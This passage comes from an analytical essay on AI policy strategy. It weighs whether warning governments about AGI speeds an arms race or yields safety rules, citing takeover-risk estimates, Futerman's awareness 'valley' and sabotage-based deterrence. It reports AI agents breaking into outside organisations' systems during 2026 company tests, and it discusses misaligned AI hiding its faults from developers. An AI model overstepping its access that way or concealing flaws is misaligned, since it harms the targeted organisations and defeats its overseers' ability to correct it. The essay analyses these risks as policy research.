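The overall level of danger does matter for harms that the formula leaves out, such as those from a bad law. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, takes superintelligence fairly seriously, but he fears that hasty rules would lock in mistakes and doubts that the US government is competent enough to write good ones. The head of the French think tank who favours private meetings with officials replies that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than a flawed law. He attributes most of his disagreement with Ball to Ball's lower estimate of that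 chance.

### Numbers that fit the formula

Researchers have published more about r than about any other term in the formula. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, compared several levels of effort. In his Plan D, which is roughly today's world, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. In his Plan A, governments enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI development. He tentatively put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, which would make r 38 percentage points. He has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, which lowers r to 26 points.

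In July 2026, Greenblatt, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published a detailed version of Plan A in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Kokotajlo and his coauthors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens, and thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. If total catastrophe and loss of control count as the same outcome, his r would be at least 35 points. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt work together, so the agreement between their estimates is weak support for either.

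The 5–20% is the whole chance of such an agreement, and g is only the part that attention adds, so the range limits how large g could be but doesn't estimate it. If r is 26 points and attention adds the 0.9 points of risk in the example, g has to be about 3.5% to break even. Attention would then have to account for about a sixth of Plan A's chance of happening if that chance is 20%, and more than two-thirds if it is 5%, which is much harder to believe. These forecasts also change quickly. By the time Kokotajlo discussed the plan with Lawfare, he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it.

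A rule can be effective without being a treaty, though. A campaign might add only one percentage point to the chance of a Plan A agreement but 15 points to the chance of a law requiring outside tests. If the agreement would reduce risk by 26 points and the law would reduce it by one, the campaign lowers expected risk by 0.26 points through the agreement and 0.15 points through the law. Someone who counts only the treaty would miss over a third of the benefit.

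The same sources allow a rough guess at v. If ten years of delay lowers the risk by 26 points, each month lowers it by about 0.2 points on average. This is probably too high for a month of ordinary delay, because Plan A also makes companies publish their research and lets other countries check on them, and some of the 26 points must come from those measures.

### Karnofsky's verdict and what it covers

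Karnofsky judges that raising awareness has been worth the lost time, but he gives no numbers. His main reason, in the Cold Takes essay, is the community of people who now work on the risks. The formula leaves out this benefit because it includes only the effect of rules. A fairer version would add the risk that extra safety researchers remove. Someone who expects little from governments could still support publicity because it brings in those researchers.

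His verdict also covers all past awareness-raising, while the adviser has to judge one more briefing. The first few hundred people to take AI risk seriously founded a research field, and convincing a few hundred more officials can't produce that benefit again. If early warnings did lead to the creation of OpenAI, a warning in 2026 can't repeat that harm either. Someone could consistently think that the early warnings were a mistake but that more publicity would now help, or the reverse.

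Karnofsky tried to publicize his work in ways that would lower m without lowering g much, though he doesn't claim to have got all the tradeoffs right. He writes in Cold Takes that he called his series "most important century" partly because a hundred-year period would be less exciting to the people he was most worried about. He discussed AI systems with the wrong goals before he discussed how soon powerful AI might come. He accepted podcast invitations but didn't look for them, because he thought people who were already curious would treat the subject in more depth.

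### The people who think publicity did harm

The case that publicity has done net harm is mostly about the founding of AI companies. *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety* excerpts a podcast interview in which the philanthropist Alexander Berger relayed the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of worrying about AI risk was to create DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up AI. Berger added that Nielsen was not necessarily right, and that the result was not clearly bad. Eliezer Yudkowsky was much harsher, writing that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". An online forum contributor pointed out that if Yudkowsky is right, even a small share of the responsibility for that launch could outweigh all the good AI safety advocates have done.

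Some people have both warned about AGI and invested in companies trying to build it. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, and Salon (2024) quotes him calling AGI "by far the biggest risk" of the century. He was also an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic.

People draw opposite conclusions from this history. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* accepts that the field had reason to keep quiet to avoid starting a race, since Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But as its title suggests, it still calls for the movement to reach ordinary people. These positions are compatible because a bestseller that inspires a few rich technologists may have a very different ratio of g to m from a campaign among voters.

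In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people who announced that AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but only accelerated it, partly because they accepted industry hype uncritically. He has always thought their predictions were very wrong. If he is right about that, false urgency may have brought a lot of money into AI, but AGI would also be further away than they predicted. That would leave more time to recover, so each lost month would probably do less harm than the people he criticises believe.

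Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, doesn't try to calculate the net effect. In *What just happened?*, he writes that he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he can't do that kind of large-scale reasoning reliably. He is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, a tendency he calls "pessimization", shouldn't have great power. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, a reply, argues that ordinary mistakes explain most of these cases and are more useful to study. Applying Ngo's rule also requires some of the reasoning he wants to avoid, because showing that a safety advocate sped up AI requires working out how fast it would have gone without that advocate.

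These critics don't say how many months were lost, and the people who favour publicity haven't measured g. The think-tank head, who has good reason to want such a measurement, calls the effect of advocacy "mostly illegible".

### Five disagreements and how to settle them

The main disagreement is probably about what would have happened without the advocates. Blaming them for the race means assuming that other developers would otherwise have started later. The founder of PauseAI, a group that organises protests for a pause, instead emphasises the role of ChatGPT, which became hugely popular while its maker, OpenAI, was announcing that it wanted to build AGI. Much of the underlying research was also public, including the transformer, the design behind most modern chatbots. Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built on it.

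Founders' and investors' private messages are the best evidence about the early years. In a May 2015 email made public in a later lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is strong evidence that worry about AI helped motivate OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about timing, because it doesn't show whether Google would have released its own chatbot one year later or five years later without OpenAI.

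People also disagree about how well warnings about AGI convey its danger as well as its power. Karnofsky says he has seen listeners take in only the power. The think-tank head describes a mixed reaction to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments in 2026. The officials he met accepted that AI could be used for cyberattacks, but most did not go on to consider loss of control. He thinks the main result in the European Union was a push for Europe to have its own AI. Campaigners could settle part of this with an experiment in which they brief a random half of a group of legislative staff, then later ask both halves whether they support safety rules and whether they support a national AGI programme. If the briefing raised support for the programme more than support for safety rules, it would be a bad one. Staff may not act on what they tell a researcher, but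 their answers would still be better evidence than anecdotes.

How much a month matters depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a few months are probably not enough, because a misaligned AI could hide its faults and developers may have to stop and start again several times. He doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but he is more hopeful about a decade in which huge numbers of trustworthy AIs do much of the research.

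If safety research needs ten years and the world has three, losing three months changes very little, because the researchers would have failed anyway. Lost months do the most harm when the time needed is close to the time available. According to Kokotajlo, a month near the end, when capable AI can help with the research, is also worth much more than a month now. Evidence on how quickly safety research progresses, with and without AI assistance, would help estimate v, but hidden faults would make apparent progress hard to trust.

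Even people who want rules disagree about whether they would work. In the online discussion of AI 2040, one critic argued that limits on large data centres would not prevent extinction, because researchers could publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. For him, r is close to zero unless governments also restrict what AI researchers may tell each other. Kokotajlo answered that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge how safe AI is. Another participant thought that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of computing power, in which case limiting computing power would slow that progress too.

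A rule can also leave the world worse off if it fails later. Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement to slow down collapsed, the race could restart with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before, and so move faster. This is why AI 2040 has both countries build their new data centres where the other side could destroy them. Tests of the monitoring equipment would show whether countries could detect cheating, and researchers could measure how much new algorithms reduce the need for chips, but countries could only find out whether a treaty would last by having one.

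The last disagreement, which also came up in the dispute over campaigning for a pause, is about whether anyone can reduce the attention AGI gets. PauseAI's founder concedes that if people could go back and stop the idea that AI can be very powerful from spreading, they probably should, but he thinks it is too late. A company that has raised money to build AGI will keep talking about it whether or not campaigners stop. One could check whether officials mention AGI less in months when advocates are quiet, but the comparison would be misleading because advocates tend to be quiet when there is no news.

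### Acting without knowing the sign

The adviser will have to decide before most of these questions are settled, and other people are deciding too. Suppose ten organisations each have the same frightening demonstration of an AI escaping its controls, and releasing the demonstration would do slightly more harm than good. Each organisation studies the question honestly and independently, and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release would help. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone and is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefit.

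They propose that each member give weight to what the others think, for example by acting only if most of them agree. If the ten organisations make their mistakes independently, a majority would be wrong only about once in 7,000 cases. But they read the same essays and hire from the same small field, so they are likely to make the same mistakes, and a vote would protect them less than this figure suggests.

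A group can also make the opposite error when any one member can block the others. The coalition that left every specific risk out of its submission to the United Nations may have made this error, if its most cautious members set the terms. The curse also matters less when the audience has already heard the message. An organisation that stays silent can prevent a minister from seeing a new demonstration, but not from hearing about AGI while AI executives are describing it on television.

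A second argument for holding back is that the adviser can still brief the minister next year but can't undo a briefing. Suppose that m in the earlier example is unknown and equally likely to be one month or five. The average is still three months, so acting now removes a net 0.1 points of risk on average. But the campaign would remove 0.5 points if m is one month and add 0.3 if it is five. Someone who could wait to learn m, and campaign only if it is one month, would remove 0.5 points half the time, or 0.25 on average. Waiting is better than acting now unless the delay destroys more than 60% of that gain.

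Waiting has this value only if the adviser learns something in the meantime, and hardly anyone is now collecting the evidence needed to estimate m or g. Waiting also lets the lobbyist describe AGI first, and it can do harm if a crisis comes before officials know anyone they trust to explain it. The think-tank head admits that his group was too slow to use the alarm over Mythos.

The adviser could start by briefing one junior minister and spend most of the meeting on loss of control. A month later, the adviser could ask what she remembers and find out what she has since asked her officials to do. If she has asked for a paper on testing rules, that is a small piece of evidence for briefing the rest of the cabinet. If she has asked what it would cost to build AGI first, the adviser has found this out before briefing the rest of the government.

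## Why partial awareness may be worse than little or full awareness

In *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, Gideon Futerman, a researcher who has worked at Oxford, argues that safety doesn't rise or fall steadily as a government learns about AGI. His argument suggests that the worst time for the adviser to stop the briefings could be when the junior minister asks what it would cost to build AGI first, though the adviser may be tempted to stop then.

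He draws a curve of how safe the US is as its government becomes more aware of AGI. While officials barely think about AGI, the country is moderately safe, because ordinary complaints about AI can still slow the industry. Safety falls when officials come to believe that AGI could give one country a decisive advantage over every other, because they then want to have it first. Safety rises again only once they also understand that the AI itself could destroy their own country, and governments that reach this point take the strongest precautions.

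Futerman marks a range on the vertical axis for the level of safety the world needs to avoid a catastrophe, because nobody knows the exact level. If the required level is low, the world might survive with a government that never thinks much about AGI. If it is high, only the far side of the valley, where awareness is high, is safe enough.

### Three routes to slowing AI

Futerman uses "slowing" to mean anything that makes superintelligence arrive later than it otherwise would. That includes declining to start a crash programme as well as signing a treaty. He describes three routes.

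On the general worries route, people who fear for their jobs, their children or their privacy demand rules that slow AI companies down. Something similar happened to nuclear power and to genetically modified crops in Europe. People worried about extinction would be a small part of this coalition. One weakness is that the coalition might restrict only the products companies sell, and companies could then build far more capable systems and keep them for themselves.

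On the existential risk route, officials slow AI because they fear it could kill everyone. Futerman thinks this can happen on a small scale when awareness is low. His example is Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in 2023 partly because of such fears, although superintelligence was not a priority for most politicians. Large measures, such as a treaty with China, would require much more awareness.

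Both of these routes are likely to fail when awareness is partial. A government that thinks it is racing for survival will override complaints about jobs and see restraint as helping its rival. That leaves the national security route, which means persuading security officials that superintelligence would endanger their country whoever built it. Futerman helped develop this argument, but he calls it fragile. An official who accepts that superintelligence would be enormously powerful, but not that it would endanger the country that built it, will want to race.

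### Whether the threat is the AI or the rival

The fragility arises because securitisation depends on persuasion, whatever the objective danger. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) describes this dependence in its summary of the theory that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998. Legislators or the public have to accept that survival is at stake, and sometimes they refuse. Futerman mentions that attempts to treat COVID as a security threat failed in parts of the United States because people were worried about the economy.

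*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that direct experience of a technology makes people harder to persuade about it. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can compare an alarming claim about chatbots with what she has seen. Nobody has used a superintelligence, so alarming claims about it should meet less resistance, whether they name the AI or China as the threat.

Two officials could agree that superintelligence threatens the nation's survival and still want opposite policies. One fears the AI itself and wants every country to stop, while the other fears China having it and wants his own country to hurry. Sears's case studies suggest that the second view usually wins. Futerman adds that it is easier to argue for, because a foreign rival is a familiar enemy and racing is an obvious response. Abiri describes a similar effect on regulation. Once politicians equate leading in AI with national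 security, they treat a policy question with several reasonable answers as a question of survival.

When Futerman wrote, shortly after the White House published its AI action plan in July 2025, he didn't think Washington had gone this far. Officials mostly talked about a general race for technology and economic strength, and they still disagreed about issues like chip exports. He wants campaigners to distinguish that race from a race to superintelligence, so that a politician can promise to win the first and oppose the second. This has probably become harder since the Trump administration began calling AI in general "super intelligence".

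Security officials may also resist evidence that undermines their strategy. According to Futerman, the American security establishment consistently played down nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would cool the planet and ruin harvests. If the theory is right, a large nuclear attack could be disastrous for the attacker even if nobody retaliated. Officials committed to beating China might similarly play down the risk of losing control of AGI.

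### The argument that an informed state would hold back

The national security route depends on showing that racing is a mistake even for a state that cares only about itself. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the belief, already held by supporters of a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability. But a sudden jump would leave developers very little time to learn how to control the system.

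The same belief would give rivals a reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Even if the project succeeded, it would be dangerous at home, because the few people controlling the system would have as large an advantage over their own courts and legislature as over foreign armies.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a choice like the one Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, in which each prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back. They illustrate this with scores of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for refraining alone. With those scores, a state should refrain if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also refrain, so even poor monitoring might be enough to support restraint. This result depends heavily on the score of 10 for mutual restraint, which is an assumption.

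In another of their examples, a partly informed government could instead choose to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build, despite knowing that it might cause human extinction. A convincing warning could change its mind by raising its estimate of the chance of losing control above 20%. An agreement could do so by lowering its estimate of the chance that China will build below 10%, but only if the United States could tell whether China was complying.

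*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats more than trust. It expects any state that tries to build superintelligence to endanger its rivals, either by losing control of it or by keeping control and dominating them. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project. They might begin by spying and secretly corrupting the AI's training, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Building data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long and still leave them open to hackers and disloyal staff. Expecting sabotage, each state would hold back. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

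Both arguments depend on governments being able to detect a rival's project. Katzke and Futerman think a secret project is unlikely because outsiders could monitor its construction, electricity use, supply chains and researchers. They concede in a footnote that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Futerman's later essay acknowledges the critics' point that deterrence fails if spies can't find the project. Suspicion alone could restart a race, since American officials who believed China had a hidden data centre might see speed as their only protection.

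Detection may not be enough for deterrence either. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the United States and China would probably not go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless, though either might if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if developers learn to protect their projects from sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes and be dangerously unstable.

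Deterrence also requires both governments to take superintelligence seriously. If American officials think Chinese leaders regard it as science fiction, they won't expect China to risk a war over it. *Triple Risk* argues that such disbelief has some benefit, because leaders who dismiss superintelligence are less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it, though they may also underestimate the danger of losing control. This is another reason to think a little awareness could be worse than none.

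### When to push for more awareness

For Futerman, whether to wake a government up depends on the chance of getting it past the valley and on whether it is already safe enough. A simple calculation shows how the two fit together. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is L at low awareness, V in the valley and F on the far side. A campaign gets the government to the far side with probability q and otherwise leaves it in the valley. The campaign helps if

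q × F + (1 − q) × V > L

which means that q must be more than (L − V) / (F − V).

With invented values of 70% for L, 50% for V and 90% for F, the campaign is worthwhile only if it has more than a 50% chance of achieving full awareness. If L is 55%, the threshold falls to 12.5%, because there is less safety to lose. If a government is already partially aware, L equals V, so any chance of reaching full awareness is worth taking. The adviser whose junior minister wants to build AGI first may therefore have more reason to keep briefing her, but not more reason to brief her colleagues.

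This assumes that a government's awareness stays the same without a campaign. Suppose instead that the government has an even chance of becoming partially aware anyway, because AI companies also talk to ministers. The chance of avoiding catastrophe without a campaign then falls from 70% to 60%, and a campaign needs only a 25% chance of producing full awareness to do as well.

### Problems with the curve

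Futerman drew his curve without measuring anything, so it gives no values for L, V or F. He also admits that "awake" is a confused concept, which he uses for a mixture of believing that superintelligence is possible, giving it priority, appreciating the advantage it would bring, and seeing it as a threat to survival. An official can do some of these without the others.

A model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, helps separate them. Two states each choose to pause or to race, and a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Their choices depend on:

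- W, the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all)
- σ, uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible
- C, how bad losing control would be, as a multiple of how good a safe win would be

If the states are equally capable, each prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C > (W / 0.3) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) − 1

and prefers to pause even if its rival races when

C > (0.85W / 0.3) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) − 1.

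The table applies these formulas to two governments that learn about the prize before they learn about the danger.

| What both governments believe | C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is doubtful and the advantage moderate (σ = 0.2, W = 0.7) | 1.5 | Both pause |
| Superintelligence is feasible and the winner takes all (σ = 0.1, W = 1) | 1.5 | Both race |
| The same, but losing control would be worse | 5 | Depends on whether they trust each other |
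| The same, but losing control would be much worse | 10 | Both pause |

The results follow Futerman's valley only because the governments learn about military advantage before they learn about loss of control. If C were 10 from the start, both would pause in every row. An adviser who explains loss of control first might therefore avoid the valley. This is a decent argument for the order Karnofsky chose in his writing.

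The starting value of 1.5 was picked for this illustration, and others would give no valley. Roussel and colleagues also, questionably, interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas it measures how much luck decides who wins. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence for now.

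Nobody knows whether any real government has little, partial or full awareness of AGI, and a government may not have a single level of awareness, as the US Treasury's role in both the AI talks and the chip restrictions suggests. A survey of officials with separate questions on feasibility, military advantage and loss of control would be more useful than an estimate of their overall awareness.

### Warning shots and the break-ins of 2026

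A warning shot is an AI incident, short of catastrophe, that changes how seriously people take the danger. Futerman thinks one could move a government past partial awareness, even after officials had started to treat AI as a contest with China, but only if people concluded that increasingly advanced AI was itself the danger. If they blamed terrorists, China or careless engineers, the incident could make things worse, because supporters of racing would say that the country needed better AI to defend itself.

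A warning shot can be politically powerful even if it isn't good evidence that AI could escape human control. Futerman points out that people have often reacted to nuclear accidents out of proportion to the risk. But a government that reacts to a misleading warning shot might write rules for the wrong danger. Futerman expects the public's interpretation to depend on what people had heard beforehand and on who explains the event best in the days and weeks after it. A frightened president might have the same effect as a warning shot without any incident, though he would have to overcome policymakers in the capital who were already committed to racing.

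During tests by companies in 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. No terrorist or foreign government was behind these attacks, so they came fairly close to the kind of incident Futerman describes. But people could also blame the attacks on careless testing.

Public concern about AI rose after the break-ins, but Navigator Research's polls can't separate their effect from that of the fight over data centres. The polls also can't show whether people came to fear the AI itself, as Futerman hoped, because the most popular answer about AI's dangers covered both criminals using AI and AI threatening humanity.

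The official reaction was mixed. The September agreement between the United States and China on reporting AI incidents suggests that both saw some shared danger. But *Triple Risk* reports that Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" that same month, and he and Bessent were still describing AI as a race after the Shenzhen meeting. The incidents probably made officials pay more attention to AI, but there is little sign that they persuaded the US government to see AI as a greater threat than China.

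## How timelines and the existing race change the calculation

How much a warning helps depends on how soon AGI will arrive and on who is already trying to build it. In December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Siméon Campos argued in *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022) that people should be more reluctant to publicise AGI risk if they expect AGI before 2030. A warning might bring governments into the race earlier. Laws would probably come too late to make up for this, because he expected the necessary shift in American public opinion to take more than seven years. If AGI came later, governments would probably notice its power anyway, so campaigners might as well explain the danger.

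Campos gave a 60% probability that avoiding publicity matters more if AGI comes early than if it comes late. This is separate from how likely he thinks publicity is to do harm. One commenter objected that the probability doesn't show how much more avoiding publicity matters. Another pointed out that people have a range of possible dates for AGI, and that moving the middle of the range by two years changes the chance of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points. Campos replied that large funders should plan for the whole range, but that a single person or organisation has to pick a deadline and work towards it.

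Campos meant this advice to hold only while governments know little about AGI. Once governments were already discussing AGI, he thought that talking about the risk of accidents was probably a good strategy. Less than a year later, the American and Chinese governments both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, so the advice soon stopped applying. Anyone who cites the 60% against publicity in 2026 is applying it to a situation that Campos excluded.

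Karl von Wendt, a novelist about to publish a book on AGI risk, thought the advice was wrong even in 2022. He cited Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the country leading in AI would rule the world, and doubted that anyone able to build AGI was waiting for a public debate before starting. Campos answered that very few people at an AI industry conference two months earlier had heard of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model. Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, added that Putin had been encouraging schoolchildren to study science and almost certainly didn't mean AGI. Campos seems to have been right that officials who were interested in AI were not yet interested in AGI.

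They also disagreed about whether a warning can be limited to one audience. Von Wendt hoped that a worried public would make AI researchers less proud of building more powerful systems. Campos thought that researchers in San Francisco cared about their peers' opinions, so campaigners should address scientists rather than the public. Von Wendt replied that journalists read scientific papers and simplify them, so a warning to scientists would reach the public anyway, in a worse form.

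### When rivals are already committed

According to the saturation argument, if five companies are each already spending all the money they can raise on building AGI, one more newspaper article about AGI can't make them hurry much more, but it might still persuade a legislator to vote for a testing law. This goes further than the claim that AGI can no longer be kept obscure, which implies only that silence is useless. If the race is saturated, speaking up is also fairly harmless.

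The usual reply is that spending can still grow. In 2022 Campos guessed that the largest training runs cost no more than $200 million, and he pointed out that a country like France could put $50 billion into AGI on its own. Much of that growth has already happened, since the biggest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on data centres. But the American economy produces around $30 trillion a year, and a government that thought its survival was at stake could spend several times the present amount.

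Governments could also become much more involved. Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to be running a crash programme for AGI, so the race may be close to saturated among companies but not among states. Such a programme could work through private companies instead of resembling the Apollo project. Belfield compared AI with cyber weapons, which private companies largely develop but which states fund, direct and use in the largest attacks. Campos suggested testing for this kind of involvement by checking whether a government spends more than $1 billion in one year on working with an AI company to speed up AGI research. If governments start spending that much, attention from officials can still speed up the race a good deal.

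Extra money would also take time to have its full effect. A chip factory takes several years to build, so money arriving in 2027 would mostly bid up the price of chips manufacturers already planned to make. Over ten years, it could pay for new factories, power stations and researchers. A crash programme could still save some time immediately, for example by pooling several companies' chips or skipping safety tests. But the saturation argument is more convincing to someone who expects AGI in two years than to someone who expects it in twenty.

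### The danger of warning too early

In 2023, after leading AI scientists had signed public warnings about extinction, a contributor to an online forum worried that campaigners had succeeded too soon. The contributor thought AGI was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty. If so, the public would spend years hearing about extinction while seeing useful products and some ordinary harms, and by 2028 the alarm might look silly. Politicians who had risked their reputations on it would be embarrassed, and campaigners would find them harder to persuade as the real danger approached.

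Campos feared publicity if AGI was close, because governments would have time to race but not to legislate. The forum contributor instead feared it if AGI was distant, because campaigners would use up the public's trust before they needed it.

Several people replied that AI would keep doing impressive things even if AGI were decades away, so the public would not think the people who raised the alarm were fools. The original contributor accepted that this was plausible and perhaps likely. Another commenter was less reassured, because impressive products that hurt nobody would look like proof that the warnings were wrong. That commenter also doubted that anger about lost jobs or misinformation would make systems safer, since it might lead only to restrictions on products.

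So far the first reply looks better. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Polls don't show that the public is tired of warnings either, since most Americans think AI is developing too fast.

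This is decent evidence against the claim that people who expected rapid progress raised a false alarm. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because AI could keep improving quickly without anyone losing control of it. People who already believe the danger is exaggerated may count every powerful system that does no great harm as a failed warning, even if nobody predicted that system would be dangerous. A forum essay from early 2025 asked critics for specific, already failed predictions of an AI catastrophe and found none that clearly qualified. It did find proposals for strict rules on systems that turned out to be fairly harmless, and it concluded that such proposals also reduce trust.

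Warnings that name a date are the easiest to discredit. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Nobody will be able to score that prediction fairly, and critics could call it false whatever happens. A campaigner can avoid this problem by saying that AGI might come soon, that it might take decades, and that some decisions can't wait until we know. One commenter on the 2025 essay thought such uncertain language would never produce urgent political action. The tradeoff is real, but a minister who has heard only "2027" will have little reason to listen in 2029 if AGI hasn't arrived.

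### The arithmetic for different situations

In the earlier accounting, attention lowers risk if g × r is greater than m × v + k. Lost trust reduces g. For example, if a campaign raises the chance of an effective rule soon by five percentage points but lowers the chance of an equally useful one later by four, g is only about one percentage point.

The inputs also depend on the state of the race and the time left for legislation. The numbers below are again invented, with r still at 20 points, v at 0.2 and k at 0.3.

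Suppose first that few people are racing and there is plenty of time to pass a law. With g at 5%, a campaign that attracts enough new competitors to bring AGI six months closer causes a net harm of 0.5 points, as in the earlier example.

Now suppose the race is saturated and little time remains. The campaign raises the chance of a rule by only 2% and brings AGI only half a month closer. It removes 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points and adds 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.4, so it breaks even. Saturation improves the result by 1.1 points, but the shortage of time worsens it by 0.6.

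The table separates the two changes. Positive numbers mean that attention lowers risk.

| | Time for a law (g = 5%) | Little time for a law (g = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Little racing so far (m = 6) | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Saturated race (m = 0.5) | +0.6 | 0 |

Campos's advice was for the case in the top right of the table, where publicity does the most harm. With these numbers, whether his condition holds changes the risk by more than a point, because publicity stops doing net harm once the race is saturated.

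The estimate of zero is sensitive to the values of k and v. If developers have already dropped most of the precautions they are willing to drop, k might be 0.1, and attention would lower risk by 0.2 points. But Kokotajlo thinks a month close to AGI is worth much more than a month now. If v were 0.6, the same campaign would raise risk by 0.2 points.

### Forecasts and legislation in late 2026

Which column of the table applies today depends on whose forecast is right. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. By its definition, an AI company would rather rely on such a system alone than on the world's best human researchers working without any AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work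 before 2028.

Their main new evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the forecasters' models had put the chance of AI having such a large effect by November at less than 4%. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Kokotajlo, one of the group, had already moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 that spring, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasts that change this much in a year are a poor basis for a plan that works only if one particular date is right.

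Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that AI is so close to replacing researchers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses internal data from Google and OpenAI. On real work, AI succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates of these task lengths were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Rapid growth could close such a gap within a few years, but Naam finds that OpenAI's figure has grown much more slowly than the forecasts implied. He also cites two economists who think greater spending explains much of the recent acceleration.

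Lee reports that LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, has a much later median date for AGI, 2050. The date is later partly because the panel's definition requires AI to beat the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's report, and superforecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress.

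Recent AI laws show roughly how long legislation takes. The last column assumes that a new law proposed in January 2027 would take just as long.

| Law | Proposed | Takes effect | Time taken | A new law would take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | January 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | November 2028 |
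| EU AI Act (duties on makers of general-purpose models) | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 months | April 2031 |

These times somewhat understate how long regulation takes. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, so supporters of SB 53 had been working on the problem for more than a year. In the comments on Campos's post, Belfield expected the EU AI Act to pass in 2023, but it passed in 2024, and the EU has since postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk uses until at least December 2027. Campos counted a policy as strong only if it did something like forcing companies to isolate their best models during training, which none of the laws in the table does.

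If Lifland and colleagues are right, a new law would come too late even at California's pace. On LEAP's median forecast, the EU could start again, take just as long, and still finish almost two decades early. But that is also long enough for governments to enter the race and build new chip factories, so the longer timeline doesn't necessarily belong in the favourable bottom left of the table.

A plan can allow for more than one forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it has no fallback in case progress takes longer. For example, the adviser could help draft an ordinary law while preparing the minister to act without one.

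### Acting faster than a legislature

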